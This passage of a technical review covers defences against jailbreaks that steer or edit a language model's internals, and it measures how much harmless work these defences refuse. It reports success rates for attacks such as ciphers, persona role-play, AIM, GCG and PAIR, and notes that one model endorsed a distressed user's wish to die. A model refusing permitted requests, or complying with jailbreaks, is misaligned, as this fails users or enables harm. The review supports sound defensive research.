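| AlpacaEval (harmless) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

Harmless requests lie between two kinds of attack along the refusal direction, so no single cutoff separates them from both. All seven kinds of attack have negative averages along the harmfulness direction, while the harmless sets have positive ones. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed the push toward answering, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

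The paper's formula makes v₂ a multiple of v₁, so the two terms add up to a single push toward or away from refusal. AdaSteer mainly adds a better way to set the size of that push. It works less cleanly on Qwen2.5-7B, where jailbreaks and harmless requests have similar positions along the harmfulness direction. The researchers credit the method's good scores on that model to tuning on the validation set.

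### Sending harmless activations to zero

AlphaSteer has no threshold and no separate formula for the strength. Sheng and colleagues compute the steering vector by multiplying the activation itself by a matrix, Δ:

h ← h + λΔh

Δ is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations of harmless requests are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the second number is always zero. A jailbreak has the activation (3, 1), which is close to the harmless activation (3, 0), and r is (4, 3).

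The first step is to delete everything that harmless requests have in common with the jailbreak. A projection matrix P does this by setting the first number to zero and keeping the second. It turns every harmless activation into (0, 0) and the jailbreak into (0, 1). The next step is to find a matrix that turns (0, 1) into (4, 3). Combined with P, it gives

Δ(x, y) = (4y, 3y)

With λ set to 1, the jailbreak moves from (3, 1) to (7, 4), while (3, 0) doesn't move. A weaker attack signal gets a weaker push, so (2, 0.5) moves by only (2, 1.5). The example shows two ways the method can fail. An attack at exactly (2, 0) gets no push, and a harmless request of a new kind, at (2, 0.4), gets an unwanted push of (1.6, 1.2).

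Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and harmless requests vary at least slightly along all of them. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the 60% of directions along which 14,000 harmless prompts vary least and treat the harmless prompts' values along those directions as zero. Within those directions, they fit the matrix to 2,000 harmful prompts by regression, with a penalty that keeps its entries small. The 2,000 prompts include none of the attack types used in the main tests.

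Using 60% of the directions is a compromise. In Llama-3.1-8B, using 10% barely affects harmless requests, but the attack success rate is 18.1%. Using 99% lowers that rate to 1.1% but also reduces the share of grade-school math problems the model solves from 81% to 33%. The method also needs many harmless examples to learn which directions to avoid. Reducing them from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered the share of XSTest prompts the steered Llama answered from 91.2% to 58%. But leaving out all the math problems made little difference to math scores, so the examples don't have to cover every subject.

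Fitting AlphaSteer to Llama took 90 seconds and left the attack success rate at 7.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data took 20 minutes, left the rate at 31.4%, and made the model's everyday answers noticeably worse.

### Using the feed-forward output as the trigger

A method from 2026 returns to an on/off switch but reads a different signal. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, start from how a layer produces its output:

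h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f is the output of its feed-forward network (MLP). CAST reads h, which mixes everything from the earlier layers, while Luo and colleagues read only f.

The reasoning is that feed-forward networks seem to store much of a model's knowledge. Each one compares its input with many learned patterns and adds the information associated with those that match. A bomb request written as code or as a story should still match patterns connected with bombs, even if it looks harmless on the surface.

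The software averages f over all the tokens of the prompt at one layer and reduces the result to 96 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between these numbers and the averages for harmful and harmless requests. If the similarity to the harmful average is higher by at least a set threshold, the software adds the refusal vector at a later layer. Luo and colleagues computed the averages from 505 harmful and 505 harmless requests, none of them jailbreaks. The method worked less well when they replaced f with h and changed nothing else, which is fairly direct evidence that f is responsible for part of the improvement.

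Feed-forward monitoring improves on CAST mostly in how the model handles harmless requests. Gemma3-4B solved 24.7% of grade-school math problems with CAST, 84.3% with feed-forward monitoring, and 84.7% without steering. CAST stopped slightly more attacks on that model.

### How the scores compare

The table shows each method's results in the main tests from its own paper, all of which are static. The AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers each use seven kinds of attack, including role-play, optimized suffixes, ciphers and requests disguised as code. Luo and colleagues use five, including persuasion and requests translated into formal logic. Some of the averages in the AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers don't match the individual scores, so the table uses averages recalculated from those scores.

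| Method and model | Average attack success rate | Most successful attack after steering | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% → 8.1% | Cipher, 18% | 94.4% → 97.9% |
| AdaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 8.3% | Text encodings, 22% | 95.0% → 91.1% |
| AdaSteer, Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% → 14.1% | Cipher, 25% | 86.3% → 92.8% |
| AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% → 7.3% | Cipher, 37% | 92.4% → 91.2% |
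| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% → 2.7% | PAIR, 12% | 97.2% → 95.6% |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% → 1.9% | PAIR, 9% | 82.0% → 79.2% |
| Feed-forward monitoring, Phi4-mini | 33.6% → 2.2% | Persuasion and formal logic, 4% each | 90.0% → 86.0% |
| Feed-forward monitoring, Gemma3-4B | 56.0% → 2.6% | Disguised tasks, 8% | 97.2% → 96.4% |
| Feed-forward monitoring, Qwen3-8B | 56.0% → 2.0% | Disguise and reconstruction, 6% | 95.2% → 94.0% |

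These are large improvements, and over-refusal rose only modestly or, in two cases, fell. The averages somewhat understate the risk, though, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. AlphaSteer reduces the average attack success rate for Llama to 7.3%, but requests written in cipher still succeed 37% of the time.

The table doesn't reliably show which method is best. The AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers share several authors, and both test Qwen2.5-7B with 100 questions from the same dataset and GPT-4o as the judge. Yet AIM, an attack prompt that tells the model to play a character with no morals, succeeded against the unsteered model 8% of the time in one paper and 75% in the other. The figures in the last column aren't fully comparable either, because Luo and colleagues count partial refusals as answers, while Zhao, Guo and colleagues don't.

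CAST's scores vary even more. Its average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B is 58.0% in the AdaSteer paper and 32.7% in the AlphaSteer paper. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, which used newer models and different attacks, the rate is between 1.4% and 7.8%. The math failures vary as well. Phi4-mini and Qwen3-8B solved nearly as many problems with CAST as without it. The threshold probably explains much of this variation. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method carefully than someone else's.

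AlphaSteer also did worse in tests once it was the older method. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes setting a separate strength for each token, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer's on all three models it tested. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 (7B), where Sheng and colleagues, who developed it, had found almost no loss. Luo and colleagues object that AlphaSteer relies on known attack patterns and often does much worse on new ones. But they didn't include it in their comparison, and Sheng and colleagues had kept the tested attack types out of its training data.

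Adaptive tests are much rarer in these papers. Sheng and colleagues ran a short one using GCG with full access to the steered model, and Luo and colleagues tried PAIR. Both report that their methods resisted these attacks well.

### Keeping the model in character

Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a new personality, such as a criminal who willingly explains how to commit crimes. For these, it may be better to steer the model back toward its usual personality than toward refusal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant that post-training produces.

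The researchers had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions. The researchers averaged each model's activations over each character's answers, and separately over the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the ordinary average minus the average over all the characters.

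A model's position on the axis is loosely related to harmful behavior. Across many role-play prompts, the position during one answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the next question at between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. However, harmful answers were very rare at the assistant's end of the axis.

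Lu and colleagues use the axis in a method called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its projection onto the axis falls below a minimum, τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection h · v is 7, then 7 − 5 is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, capping adds only enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

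The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which included both ordinary and in-character answers. This is close to the average projection for the model's ordinary answers, so capping must also nudge a fair number of those. They applied the cap at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping a single layer had little useful effect.

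The test of capping was static, using 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts from an existing dataset. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. If that is a relative reduction, as the description suggests, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks still worked.

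Steering didn't lower the models' overall performance on ability tests, and some settings slightly improved individual scores. Lu and colleagues gave each model four tests: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on grade-school math and 171 on emotional intelligence. But they chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and ability tests, so the figures probably make the method look a little better than it is.

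With capping, Qwen often didn't refuse outright. In one conversation, a prompt told it to be a broker of insider-trading information. The capped model accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or declined the unethical requests. This is gentler than a flat refusal, which may be one reason capping has such small side effects.

Capping also helps with failures that involve no attack. Models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of their own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, Llama identified the signs of serious distress. A filter for dangerous topics could easily miss such a case. However, a few replayed conversations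 are weak evidence about how often capping would work.

### What it takes to use steering

Steering a model requires access to its activations, so a business that only sends prompts to another company's model has to ask the provider for the patch.

The developer also has to tune the method for each model. Sheng and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. Luo and colleagues read the feed-forward output at layer 16 in two of their models and layer 22 in the third. Small errors in the strength can matter a lot. Against one version of FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request, AlphaSteer stopped none of the attacks on Llama at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. A developer who had tuned the strength on easier attacks could have settled on 0.4 without noticing that it failed against this one.

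Tuning is quick. Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour, most of it spent searching for the condition's layer and threshold. But a vector computed for one version of a model may not work on the next, so the developer should at least retest the patch after every round of fine-tuning.

It is less clear how well these methods work on frontier systems. AdaSteer was tested on models with up to 14 billion weights, AlphaSteer on models with up to 9 billion, and feed-forward monitoring on models with up to 8 billion. Activation capping has worked on a model with 70 billion weights, but Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode in their tests and note that none of their models was a frontier system.

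Steering adds little computation. Activation addition and CAST need a few thousand extra operations per token in each steered layer. AlphaSteer needs more because it multiplies the activation by a full matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers, this takes about 17 million multiplications per token in each steered layer. The model itself performs about 8 billion per token, so steering ten layers would add roughly 2%.

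## What harmless behavior does steering break?

The tests so far measured harmless behavior with general collections of prompts, such as everyday questions, math problems and XSTest. A patch is more likely to break harmless behavior that resembles the behavior it is meant to stop. After patching a model that explained how to break into a hospital's network, for example, a developer needs to know whether the model will still explain how hospitals protect their networks.

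### Testing the requests next door

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure this. They gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and weak or malformed prompts, and sent them to eight open-weight models. A classifier flagged 6,380 answers that seemed to give harmful help. A language model ranked these in pairwise comparisons, and the researchers read the top 200 from each of the eight models and kept 50. Of the resulting 400 failures, 38.5% involve weapons, 36% involve computer attacks, and the rest involve crime, fraud and abuse.

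A language model then generated the 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbors of each failure. Two scores summarize how the patched model handles them:

- The harmful neighbor correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refuses.
- The benign neighbor preservation score is the share of the 10 harmless neighbors that it doesn't refuse.

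Suppose a model has explained how to steal a car without the owner noticing. After a patch, it refuses the original prompt and 16 of the 19 variants, so the correction score is 17/20, or 85%. It answers all five harmless questions that share the original prompt's structure, such as how to decorate a car without the owner noticing. But it answers only two of the five that reuse the alarming words. For example, it refuses to say which cars thieves steal most often. It has answered seven of the ten harmless questions, so the preservation score is 7/10, or 70%.

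Canesse and colleagues tested always-on steering and three more selective methods. CAST adds the refusal vector only when a request triggers it, AdaSteer sets the strength for each request, and AlphaSteer computes a steering vector that should be zero on harmless requests. The researchers also tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Each cell in the table shows the correction, preservation and MMLU scores, in percent.

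| Steering | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 / 66.5 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 62.0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 68.3 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 58.4 |
| Always on | 95.6 / 66.8 / 45.7 | 89.9 / 63.2 / 40.4 | 88.4 / 47.8 / 62.1 | 87.1 / 28.4 / 41.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / 63.1 | 67.5 / 91.4 / 60.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 / 68.2 | 58.5 / 76.8 / 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / 64.0 | 77.2 / 96.0 / 50.2 | 88.5 / 65.3 / 62.5 | 87.6 / 86.7 / 54.4 |
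| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / 61.6 | 73.2 / 95.8 / 51.7 | 87.7 / 73.8 / 65.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 / 48.2 |

Always-on steering broke the most harmless behavior. It raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but cut its answer rate on similar harmless prompts from 98.8% to 28.4%. Most of that loss was avoidable, because with AdaSteer Gemma refused about as many harmful prompts and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones.

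CAST used the same refusal vector at the same strength as always-on steering, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how often CAST's trigger fires. In Llama, CAST produced 88% as many extra refusals of harmful prompts as always-on steering (50.3 points against 57.2), and 53% as many on harmless neighbors (26.3 points against 49.3). The trigger therefore seems to fire on about half of the harmless neighbors. Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points with CAST, compared with 6.2 points with always-on steering, so the trigger hardly ever fires on exam questions. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the extra refusals of harmless neighbors.

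The opposite happened with Mistral. With either AlphaSteer or AdaSteer, it still answered about 96% of the harmless neighbors, but its MMLU score fell by 10.3 points with AlphaSteer and 11.9 with AdaSteer. Neither method has an on/off trigger, so both can slightly steer the model on any request, which may be enough to spoil an answer without turning it into a refusal. The preservation score misses this damage because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is wrong or garbled, so both MMLU and the preservation score are needed.

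AlphaSteer's losses on MMLU are somewhat surprising, because Sheng and colleagues designed it not to affect harmless requests, and in their plots for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B it barely moves the activations of harmless prompts. But Canesse and colleagues fitted it to other harmless prompts, from two collections of instructions, and MMLU's exam questions may be too different from those.

Which harmless requests are affected also depends on the steering method and the model. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless requests that shared the harmful prompt's structure, and refused few that shared its words. With CAST, structure mattered more in Llama and wording more in Gemma. A developer who tests only requests with alarming words could miss most of the failures.

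These scores are not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. Each model has only fifty failures, and Canesse and colleagues give no error bars. When they generated the neighbors with GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation score fell from 70.8% to 60.6% for Llama and from 76.8% to 66.4% for Gemma. The ranking of the methods, averaged over the four models, stayed the same.

The order changed in Llama-4-Scout, a model with 109 billion weights. It answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbors with always-on steering, compared with 74.8% with AlphaSteer. But always-on steering also stopped fewer harmful prompts, with a correction score of 62.5% against AlphaSteer's 79.7%. Tuning had probably set always-on steering to a lower strength, so some of the apparent difference between the methods may be due to strength.

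### Steering with narrower features

One possible cause of the side effects is that a refusal vector mixes refusal with other things. Researchers have tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction with a variable strength. Because few features are active at once, many correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone. To steer the model, a developer holds one feature at a high strength, called clamping, and converts the sum back into an activation.

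In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They found fewer than 100 features that were active while the model wrote a single refusal, and tested which of them increased refusals. The table shows the results of clamping the best one at two strengths.

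| | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school math | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At steering strength 12, the model scored only moderately better on the MMLU exam than the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that the low score came from wrong answers, with no refusals, and that the model chose option C much more often than any other.

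The researchers then clamped a feature connected with Western philosophy, to see whether refusal was the cause of the damage. Scores could fall even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that forcing any feature to a high value causes the damage. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more mildly, which makes it less likely that the problem is a weakness of one small autoencoder. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, refusals of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, and the MMLU score fell by about nine points.

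Using several features at once doesn't make steering much more selective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* averages the directions of ten refusal features and tests the result on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Before steering, the models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. After strong steering, Gemma refused between 71% and 100% of the harmful prompts and between 65% and 100% of the harmless ones, depending on which category of refusal the features came from.

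A written instruction compares fairly well with clamping. When O'Brien and colleagues told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before responding, the success rate of a multi-turn attack fell from 55.9% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% under clamping at strength 12. The instruction lowered the MMLU score by less than one point, but it raised refusals of harmless requests to 18.1% and was much less effective than clamping against single harmful prompts.

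Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, got better results by combining two changes. They switched off the features that supported the start of a harmful answer, and strengthened features that are active during refusals. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests fell from 90.3% to 26.3%. The side effects depended heavily on how they measured them:

| | No steering | Every request steered | Steered only on a trigger |
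|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Open-ended conversation, out of 10 | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Matching harmless prompts refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

The drop on the exam looks tolerable, but the conversation score fell by more than half. The exam is multiple choice, so each answer needs only one letter, while small errors can build up over a long conversational answer. A developer should therefore read some of the steered model's ordinary answers as well as check its exam scores.

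If a patch is judged only by attack success rate, unusable text can also make it look safer than it is. On one set of harmful requests, an older method that Ding and colleagues tested reduced harmful answers to zero because every output was empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

The trigger removed nearly all the side effects and let only slightly more harmful answers through (26.7%). O'Brien and colleagues had similarly suggested steering only when a prompt classifier signals a need for it. A good trigger seems to matter more than a narrow feature. But Ding and colleagues took their harmless test prompts from the same collection as the prompts they used to set the trigger, so the trigger might do worse on unfamiliar requests.

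### When steering has nothing to do with safety

Developers also steer models to make them more useful, and this can weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from only harmless data and added them to three models. One vector made the models more willing to answer, and another made them write JSON, a structured format that software can read.

Both vectors worked as intended. Without steering, Llama-3-8B refused 2 of 100 harmless prompts, and with compliance steering it refused none. But compliance steering also raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak, from 2% to 38.5%. That harm far outweighs the benefit of two more answers per hundred harmless prompts, though it was perhaps predictable, since the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed.

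The effect of JSON steering is harder to foresee. It raised the share of valid JSON in Llama-2-7B's output from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate on the same 400 requests from 0% to 11.5%. With an automated jailbreak, the rate rose from 77% to 88.75%. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but each was tested on only 50 requests, and the smallest increase was two extra successes.

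Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues had shown that refusal training has most of its effect on those same tokens. An answer that starts with the opening bracket of a JSON file has already passed the point where the model would normally write "I cannot". In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector reduced the damage.

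Steering with vectors for other traits can make a model much easier or harder to jailbreak. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points or lowered them by up to 50. The largest changes came when they combined steering with simple jailbreak templates. A trait's name didn't reliably indicate its effect. For example, steering models toward coordinating with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak.

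The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effects much better. For one of the templates, the cosine similarity between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. A vector that pointed partly along the refusal direction also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests, and one that pointed the other way made them refuse fewer.

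A developer can calculate this overlap before using a vector, but subtracting it only partly solves the problem. When Li and colleagues subtracted it, the average change in attack success shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

Steering for a harmless purpose can also cause over-refusal. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that an existing method for making models more truthful raised Llama 2 7B's refusals to 31% of its answers. A refusal contains no false claims, so it would score well on a measure of truthfulness alone. *SteeringSafety* (2025) covers a wider range of side effects and finds that social behaviors, such as sycophancy, are the most vulnerable, while reasoning is mostly unaffected, so tests of reasoning are likely to miss many of the side effects. Xiong and colleagues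 recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

### Harmless requests refused per attack stopped

Suppose again that a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. This time, the harmless requests fall into two groups:

- 10,000 resemble harmful requests as closely as PatchBench's neighbors do.
- The other 989,000 look harmless, and steering doesn't make the model refuse any more of them.

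Suppose also that the service runs Gemma-3-4B, and that steering changes its refusals as it did in PatchBench. The number of harmless requests refused for each attack stopped is then

(10,000 × b) / (1,000 × a)

where a is the increase in the share of attacks the model refuses and b is the increase in the share of similar harmless requests it refuses. For always-on steering, a is 0.871 − 0.182, or 0.689, and b is 0.988 − 0.284, or 0.704. The patch stops 689 attacks and refuses 7,040 more harmless requests, or about ten for each attack.

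| Steering | Attacks stopped | Extra harmless requests refused | Refused per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 689 | 7,040 | 10.2 |
| CAST | 403 | 2,200 | 5.5 |
| AdaSteer | 694 | 1,210 | 1.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 476 | 400 | 0.8 |

AlphaSteer refuses the fewest harmless questions for each attack it stops, but AdaSteer stops almost 50% more attacks. Which is better depends on what the attackers are trying to get. Refusing ten harmless questions is probably worth it to prevent one useful answer about nerve agents, but not to prevent one insulting poem.

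The ratios depend more on the assumptions than on the choice of method. If only 100 of the million requests are attacks, every ratio becomes ten times as large. If AlphaSteer also makes the model refuse 0.5% of the 989,000 ordinary requests, that adds 4,945 refusals and raises its ratio from 0.8 to 11.2. PatchBench can't rule this out, because it measures refusals only near the hole.

Even a good trigger will mostly fire on harmless requests when attacks are rare. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the trigger fired on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, a service that receives 1,000 attacks and about a million harmless requests a day would steer 993 of the attacks and about 35,000 of the harmless requests. The model wouldn't refuse all of those harmless requests, but many of its answers would be worse. The trigger may well fire on a smaller share of ordinary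 harmless traffic, since some of the harmless test prompts closely resembled harmful ones.

### Many patches at once

PatchBench uses single prompts, so it can't detect damage that appears only later in a conversation. It also doesn't include an attacker who adjusts the harmful variants to get around the patch.

The largest gap in Canesse and colleagues' study is that it doesn't test how patches add up. They fitted one steering setup per model and tested it around all fifty of that model's failures. They drew most of the harmful examples for fitting from many different failures, so each setup is closer to a general increase in caution than to the repair of one hole. A developer who patches holes as people report them would end up with dozens of separate patches running together. Canesse and colleagues leave to future work whether such patches interfere with each other and whether their side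 effects accumulate.

Small side effects could add up quickly across patches. If each patch made the model refuse 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, fifty patches would make it refuse 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Patches for similar holes would often make the model refuse the same harmless requests, which would reduce the total.

This calculation also leaves out the combined effect of several steering vectors. Suppose again that a model refuses any request whose projection onto the refusal direction is above 3, and that a harmless question about birdhouses starts at 1.5. A patch that adds 0.4 doesn't visibly change the answer, and it would pass any test the developer ran on that patch alone. Four such patches raise the projection to 3.1, and the model refuses.

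## Can the weights be edited so that the hole is gone?

A weight edit changes the stored numbers once, so unlike steering it needs no extra code or computation while the model runs. But the model uses the edited matrix for every text, so a developer may not be able to affect only the requests in the hole.

### A layer as a memory

The best-known editing methods change the feed-forward network, or MLP, in one or more layers. This network works in two stages. The first stage turns the activation at a token into a list of numbers called the key, which records how strongly the input matches each of thousands of learned patterns. The second stage multiplies the key k by a matrix W, called the down-projection, to get the value:

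v = Wk

The layer then adds v to the activation. On this view, the model uses the network as a memory to look things up. For example, at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key matches patterns connected with the landmark, and the value adds information such as its location in Paris.

Meng and colleagues used this view in 2022 to develop ROME, a method for changing single facts. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in London, they record its key, k\*, and search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "London". They then add a matrix ΔW to W so that k\* returns v\*:

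ΔW = r k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

- r is v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the current one.
- k\*ᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column.
- C summarizes the keys of ordinary text. It equals K₀K₀ᵀ, where each column of K₀ is a key recorded on a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse.

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. Suppose W is also the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so it maps every key to itself, and the edit must make it map the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). Then r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. ΔW has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

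| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works and leaves the value for (0, 1) unchanged, but it also unintentionally changes the value for (0.6, 0.8). In this example, the value of any other key x changes by (k\* · x) times r. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so its value changes by 60% as much. Side effects therefore grow with a key's overlap with the edited key, and only keys at right angles to it are unaffected.

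C reduces the damage to ordinary text. Suppose the edited key is (1, 1), and ordinary keys have a much larger first number than second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives the key (1, 0) 10% of the change and (0, 1) 90% of it. With the identity matrix in place of C, each would get 50%. Most of the side effects therefore fall in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. But this protects typical Wikipedia text, not necessarily harmless questions about bombs.

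Meng and colleagues extended the method to many edits at once in MEMIT:

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K has one column for each key to be edited, and R has one column for each difference r. ROME forces the edited key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances the new values against the old ones. In the first example, with C still the identity, MEMIT would move the value of (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

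### From editing facts to adding refusals

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, used the MEMIT formula against jailbreaks. Instead of linking "Eiffel Tower" to London, they link words such as "bomb" to a refusal. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each of 200 harmful requests and picks out the word or phrase that makes it harmful.
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences that contain this word.
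3. The researchers run the model on the sentences, record the key at the harmful word and average the five results to get k\*.
4. They search for v\*, a value that makes the model respond to the harmful request with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."
5. They put all the keys and values into the MEMIT formula and update the down-projections of two layers, the seventh and eighth in Llama-2-7B. Spreading the change over two layers keeps it smaller in each.

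The search in step 4 adjusts v\* 25 times to reduce the sum of two terms:

−log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ · KL

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, from 4.6 at a probability of 1% to 0.1 at 90%. The second term penalizes drift on harmless text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on a harmless question, such as "What is a bomb?", have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they haven't changed. The weight λ, set to 0.0625, determines how much the penalty counts.

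*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends DELMAN to models that also accept images. Several people worked on both papers, and the two methods are essentially the same for text. With images, EVA also finds the part of the image that gets the most attention from the harmful word in the request, and edits the key there too. Editing Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training, took 24 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning an adapter took an hour and a half.

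The edit works better when every harmful word leads to the same refusal. Without the edit, GCG's optimized suffixes jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B 54.5% of the time. Editing the model toward a single stock refusal reduced this to 0.75%, but editing it toward refusals written for each request reduced it only to 21.25%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a change to so few weights can't teach the model many different responses. The drawback of the stock refusal is that users who trigger the edit get a curt apology with no explanation.

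### How the edited models hold up

Wang and colleagues tested EVA on five text models with three kinds of attack (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). They ran each attack with four sets of harmful requests. The edit had used requests from only one of these sets. In the static test, they used jailbreaks created for the original model. In the adaptive test, they ran the attacks again on the edited model. The last column shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

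| Model | Attack success before the edit | After, static | After, adaptive | Most successful adaptive attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 21% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 6.89 → 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 28% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 23% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

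These are good results, and the adaptive test makes them more convincing than most of the evidence for steering. The edit holds up well in the two Llama models. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, the attack success rate is more than nine times as high in the adaptive test as in the static one, so the static test alone would have made the patch look far stronger than it is. Image attacks showed a similar pattern. Images optimized to jailbreak LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both text and pictures, worked 63.5% of the time before the edit and never afterward, but images optimized against the edited model worked 12.5% of the time.

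Even the adaptive test may be too easy. GCG and AutoDAN add text around a harmful request, so the word "bomb" normally stays in the prompt, where the edited key can match it. A request in cipher or in Swahili contains different tokens and could well produce different keys. Ciphers were among the most successful attacks against steered models, but EVA's text tests don't include them.

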